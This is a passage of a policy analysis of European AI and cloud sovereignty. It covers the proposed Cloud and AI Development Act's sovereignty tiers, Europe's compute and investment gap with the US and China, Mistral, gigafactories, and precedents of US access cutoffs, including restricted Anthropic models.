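| 2 | Independent audit, reviewed every year | More independence from foreign countries, including in software | Yes, through some "sovereign cloud" arrangements |
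| 3 | Independent audit, reviewed every year | No foreign control, with exceptions for approved countries | Only if the Commission approved the United States |
| 4 | Independent audit, reviewed every year | The strictest criteria, for the most critical activities, such as defence | In practice, no |

The Commission could approve a country for level 3 only if it found that the country's government could not force a provider to disrupt its service. The country would also have to keep its cloud market and public tenders open to European companies.

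National governments would first identify which public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence. Those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4, and the rest would need level 1. If the health ministry's records counted as relevant to public order, the ministry could no longer buy an ordinary American cloud service, but it might still choose a hyperscaler's technology under a level 2 arrangement. If its existing service fell short, it would have up to 12 months to move.

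In exceptional cases the ministry could itself decide to buy an unrecognised service, if it justified the decision. It could do so if no suitable recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions address much of the objection about cost and quality, but they also give officials who prefer their current supplier several ways to keep it.

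Private companies would have no such duty at first, but the Commission could later require risk assessments from those in critical sectors. In *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), the law firm Jones Day sees immediate consequences for American hyperscalers and business software companies.

### Where the act falls short of EuroStack

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, analysed the proposal with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European stack. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, where the main condition is the location of the data. She also warns that the levels could become a ceiling, because authorities could not set stricter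 requirements for activities outside public order.

The act includes a weak European preference. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders credit for contributing to European technology, but these criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive". Under Bria's rule, by contrast, European origin would be decisive unless the buyer could justify an exception.

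Sources disagree about whether the rules cover hardware. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the top level as effectively reserved for suppliers with European-made hardware and software. Irion finds that the sovereignty assessment expressly leaves hardware out. Her reading is probably the safer one because it comes from a detailed legal study. If she is right, even a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

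Jones Day calls the draft's "open source first" principle a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. But the draft's article on the principle only directs governments to encourage the use of open source, and Irion recommends turning this into a real obligation.

Some of the act's smaller measures are closer to EuroStack's proposals. Public bodies could share spare computing capacity through a voluntary "EuroCloud Federation", and the Commission could buy cloud services on behalf of many authorities at once. Governments would aim to award 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized firms. The act has no equivalent of Bria's fund and would rely on money from existing or planned EU programmes.

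The Commission wants European providers to double their share of the cloud market to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Public purchasing alone is unlikely to achieve this. If public bodies accounted for a fifth of all cloud spending, and activities above level 1 for 30% of that, moving all those contracts from American to European companies would add six of the 15 percentage points needed.

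The plans to speed up data centre construction could even strengthen the American companies' position, since operators often lease new capacity to hyperscalers. The Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years and to have permits issued within 12 months in special zones. Projects can also win "strategic" status by meeting two of five criteria, none of which concerns who owns the site. The Commission plans to monitor the share of capacity that European providers own, but the draft sets no target for it.

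### The proposal in Parliament and Council

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, attacked the act on the day it appeared, arguing that it would discriminate against foreign companies and divide the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The fragmentation charge is weak because a single set of levels would replace differing national criteria. The discrimination charge has more substance at levels 3 and 4, where foreign control can disqualify a provider however secure its service is.

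Members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November. A week later, the proposal was still in the legislative process, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The briefing describes several European organisations as supportive and most of the critics as non-European.

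If Parliament and the Council take the usual 19 months or so, they will adopt the act around January 2028. Its rules would apply a year later, and governments would have that year to complete their first risk assessments. A ministry that then had to change provider could keep its American service until around the start of 2030.

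## Can the EU become an AI pole?

An AI pole is a country or bloc that develops its own leading AI and that others depend on, as they now depend on the United States and China. Becoming one is a higher aim than AI sovereignty. The EU could use decent models of its own to protect its hospitals and ministries from being cut off from foreign AI, but nobody abroad would depend on those models.

### Where Europe stands

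| Measure | Europe | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | about 5% | 72% | about 10% | Latest estimates, 2026 |
| Private investment in AI | $20.9 billion | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 |
| Private investment in generative AI | $3.2 billion | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 2025 |
| Notable AI models | 2 | 50 | 30 | 2025 |
| Firms using generative AI | 37% (EU only) | 36% | not stated | 2025 |

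The European share of compute, or processing power, is an estimate from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about the continent's future in AI. The share is down from 6–7% in early 2025. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the other two shares from customs records and Chinese production since 2022. The methods differ, so the row gives only a rough comparison. It also shows where the chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

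The investment and model figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. Private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe. Europe attracted more of it than China, but the Chinese figure leaves out state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Of Europe's two notable models, one was French and one British, so the EU's count is one. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for technical advances or influence, and a different selection might include more European models but would hardly close a gap of 50 to one.

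Europe does much better at using AI. The European Investment Bank, or EIB (2025), found that almost the same share of firms use generative AI in the EU and the United States. However, American firms that use AI apply it more widely. According to Supply Chain Digital's *EU Firms Betting Big on Green and Digital Supply Chains*, 81% of them use it in more than two activities, compared with 55% of European users.

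Official EU statistics on data.europa.eu show lower adoption, with 20.0% of firms using any AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The EIB gives more weight to large firms, which adopt AI sooner, and this probably explains much of the difference. Adoption ranges from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania (The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* has the list).

### Mistral as the test case

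Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single round 18 months earlier. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung led Mistral's round and that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was among the co-leaders. The EU is therefore now investing directly in a model developer, which the gigafactory programme does not do.

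Mistral's revenue is growing fast from a small base. In February 2026 Mensch put its annualized revenue at more than $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. The company has also started to build its own computing sites. In March it borrowed $830 million to equip one at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 processors. Each has about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100, so the site would have the power of roughly 35,000 H100s, more than JUPITER. Another site, in the Swedish town of Borlänge, is due to open in 2027.

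The model results are less impressive, with Mistral behind the leading Chinese developers as well as the American ones. On LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes on anonymous answers, Mistral Large 3 entered in December 2025 in sixth place among open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers dominated that group. According to Stanford HAI, the top American model led China's best by just 2.7% in March 2026.

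Mistral increasingly competes on control instead. It argues that customers used to ask who had the most powerful model, but now ask how to use AI without giving up control of it. More than 125 large companies use its products, including Airbus and HSBC. Mistral calls itself the only AI company to build the whole stack of open-weight models, infrastructure and products. That claim is hard to accept, because Google also publishes open-weight models and designs its own chips. Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia, which is also an investor in the company.

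### Seven gigafactories and one site in Texas

If the EU finds the money for phase two, its seven gigafactories will together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents around the end of the decade. Oracle planned about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which began operating in 2025 and was still expanding in 2026. At 2.5 H100s each, those processors equal about one million H100s. The seven European sites combined would have about 60% of Abilene's planned capacity, several years later. The largest site, according to Epoch AI, is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

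The comparison with the world total is worse, because that total is growing so fast. Stanford HAI estimates it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The seven sites would be 3.5% of that, but the total will be much larger by the time they open. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031, including almost 21 in Europe. The tender's minimum computing loads add up to 0.93 gigawatts, or about 0.25% of the world total and less than 5% of Europe's. Most of the European growth would come from other projects, some of which developers have only announced.

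The gigafactories could still matter a great deal to a European developer that could use most of one at once. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, each with about the same processing power as an H100. A large gigafactory would have more than 30 times the processing power of those 3,000 chips.

### Four ways to use Europe's dependence against it

The Commission has warned that reliance on hyperscalers exposes data to foreign governments and puts services at risk of interruption (Shelton, 2026, *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*). Both dangers have precedents, as do restrictions on chips and models.

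The oldest concern is American authorities' access to European data. The 2018 US CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if the servers are abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He answered under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. Level 1 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require data to stay inside the EU, but US providers would still have to comply with American orders for it.

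A supplier can also withdraw a service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May journalists reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. The court as a whole kept its service, so the case is narrower than many accounts suggest, but a US sanctions order was enough to cut an official in Europe off from his email. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

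In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published limits on AI chip exports that divided the EU. They left ten member states almost unrestricted and capped the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country until the end of 2027, although companies could apply to exceed it. Without permission, Portugal could not have fully equipped even a medium-sized gigafactory. The Trump administration withdrew the limits in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

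### The summer without Mythos

The most recent case concerns AI models themselves. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws in software, only to selected organisations. The model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, but no European institution could see the findings. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Anthropic eventually invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join the access programme.

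In June, before ENISA could use the model, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both newer models worldwide in response, according to *ENISA and Anthropic Meet Amid Growing AI Trade Tensions* (Miller, 2026). Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version, but ENISA did not have it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

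Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). The Commission had used almost the same words about the chip rules 17 months earlier. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). In September ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5, but not the newer version 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

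Nothing suggests that the order was aimed at Europe, and American customers lost the two models too. It is still the clearest precedent for AI, because it restricted the models themselves, which Anthropic could have switched off from the United States even if Europeans had owned the data centres. Only a comparable European model, or one that Europeans had already downloaded, would have helped.

### What Europe could withhold

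Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip and cannot do so without these machines. Europe 2031 forecasts that EUV lithography will be one of the main limits on the growth of compute up to 2031.

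Stopping ASML's deliveries would be a slow and painful way for Europe to exert pressure. Factories would continue to make chips on the machines they have, although they would eventually need ASML's parts and engineers. The cutoff would first hurt TSMC and Samsung, not the American government, and Europe would run short of chips along with everyone else. ASML also makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the company. The Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the export licences, and so far it has largely followed American policy by refusing to let EUV machines go to China.

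Europe would gain more by using ASML in bargaining than by threatening to stop its deliveries. Europe 2031 proposes that Europe use its place in the supply chain to obtain more American chips for its sites. The exchange would be plausible, since both sides would lose from a breakdown.

The EU's other source of leverage is its market. American companies want to keep selling to Europeans, and a 2023 EU law against economic coercion allows the bloc to restrict foreign companies' access to public contracts and services trade. The AI Act gives the Commission a more specific tool. During the dispute over Mythos, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the enforcement powers starting in August 2026 would secure access if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA got access the following month, but Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic,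 so there is no proof that the powers made the difference. They would be little help against an American export order, because Anthropic would have to obey that first. And while Europe has no substitute for American AI, shutting it out of the market would cut European firms off from it, as they fear Washington might.

### Build a European frontier laboratory

Mistral is the natural advocate of a European frontier laboratory, and Mensch wants the EU to concentrate its computing money on one much larger project. The Mythos affair is the best argument for this. When a new model can find flaws in banking software, the countries that have it can repair their systems first, and an older model is a poor substitute. Buyers outside Europe may also want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers, and Mistral already operates in 20 countries.

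The obvious objection is cost. Draghi puts the cost of training one frontier model at $10 billion by the end of the decade, about three times what Mistral has just raised for research, computing and expansion combined. In 2025, American investors put 50 times as much private money into generative AI as European investors did.

Supporters can point to China, which is close behind the United States with about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger has an estimated 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Following the leaders evidently takes much less compute than overtaking them. But China has twice Europe's share of compute, and its state funds can back a few companies without the agreement of 27 governments. A European laboratory could conceivably stay a few months behind the frontier if the EU concentrated its money, but dividing it among seven sites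 chosen partly for geographical balance is a poor way to achieve this.

### Concentrate on using AI in industry

Vladimír Dlouhý, president of Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, thinks the true test is whether businesses can turn AI into productivity and growth. He says so in his foreword to *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study by the association's economist (Colajanni, 2026). Draghi's plan for AI in ten industries rests on similar reasoning. A machine builder that uses an American model to make better products still keeps most of the gain.

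The evidence on AI and productivity is encouraging. Colajanni finds higher labour productivity where more firms use AI, especially for image recognition and process automation, although productive firms may adopt AI sooner. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by using the adoption rates of comparable American firms to isolate the technology's effect. It finds that AI raises labour productivity by 4%, using data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. That would equal more than five years of growth at Europe's average rate of 0.7% a year since 2015, but it would be a one-time gain, limited to firms that adopt AI. Colajanni also finds that small firms lag in every country she studied.

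Successful adoption would make Europe more dependent, however. The EIB credits AI with about 12% of the EU's productivity growth since 2019, but it also expects generative AI to increase the EU's reliance on foreign technology. A factory that has rebuilt its production around an American model has more to lose if access is cut off than one that never adopted it.

Open-weight models, including the many good Chinese ones, are the best answer to the risk of losing access to foreign AI. A company can download one and run it on its own servers, where neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. Most firms don't need a European frontier model, because a model some months behind the best is usually good enough for translation, customer service or quality control.

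The delay matters more for cyber defence, where attackers may have the newest tools. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their models, and the copies in Europe would slowly become outdated. Hidden faults in a downloaded model are also harder for users to find without the training code, which developers did not release for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A European developer of open-weight models would reduce these risks even if its models were never the best in the world.

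### Rely on allies and insure against cut-offs

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed in June 2026 that the United States and its allies build AI compute together. American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, but shortages of grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition increasingly hold them back at home, while Gulf states offer them energy and capital. This gives Washington a reason to want sites in friendly countries. Europe 2031 adds that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that holds a meaningful share of the world's compute.

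But hosting a data centre does not give Europe control of it, because an American company with servers in France still has to obey American orders. The events of June 2026 also showed that being an ally does not guarantee access. The position therefore needs its second half, the insurance. A hospital could test an open-weight model on European-run servers in advance and switch to it if its American supplier disappeared. The service would be worse for a while, but it would continue. This is far cheaper than a frontier laboratory, and it works even if relations with Washington stay good. However, ministries and companies rarely pay to rehearse for an emergency unless someone makes them.

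### Doubt that any affordable effort is enough

The sceptics' simplest argument, made by the American economics writer James Pethokoukis, is that American companies are outspending the EU. According to Traders Union's *Europe at 5 percent of global AI compute while U.S. dominates*, the EU's flagship plan of about $230 billion is spread over several years, while American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on AI infrastructure. The comparison favours the EU, which has so far firmly committed only €1 billion to the gigafactories.

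But Europe does not need to match American spending to be better off. A tenth of America's compute could keep essential services running in a crisis, and one good European developer would give customers an alternative. A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that Europe would be a better-protected customer rather than an AI pole.

Europe 2031 proposes a larger expansion that would give Europe 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, or about 56 gigawatts instead of 21. The Commission expects about one gigawatt of gigafactories to require roughly €30 billion. At that rate, the additional 35 gigawatts would cost around €1 trillion. Spread over five years, that is some €200 billion a year, about a quarter of the extra annual investment that Draghi called for. Taxpayers would not have to provide most of the money, because the plan relies partly on American AI companies choosing to build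 in Europe. The capacity they built would count towards Europe's 15% but remain subject to orders from American authorities.
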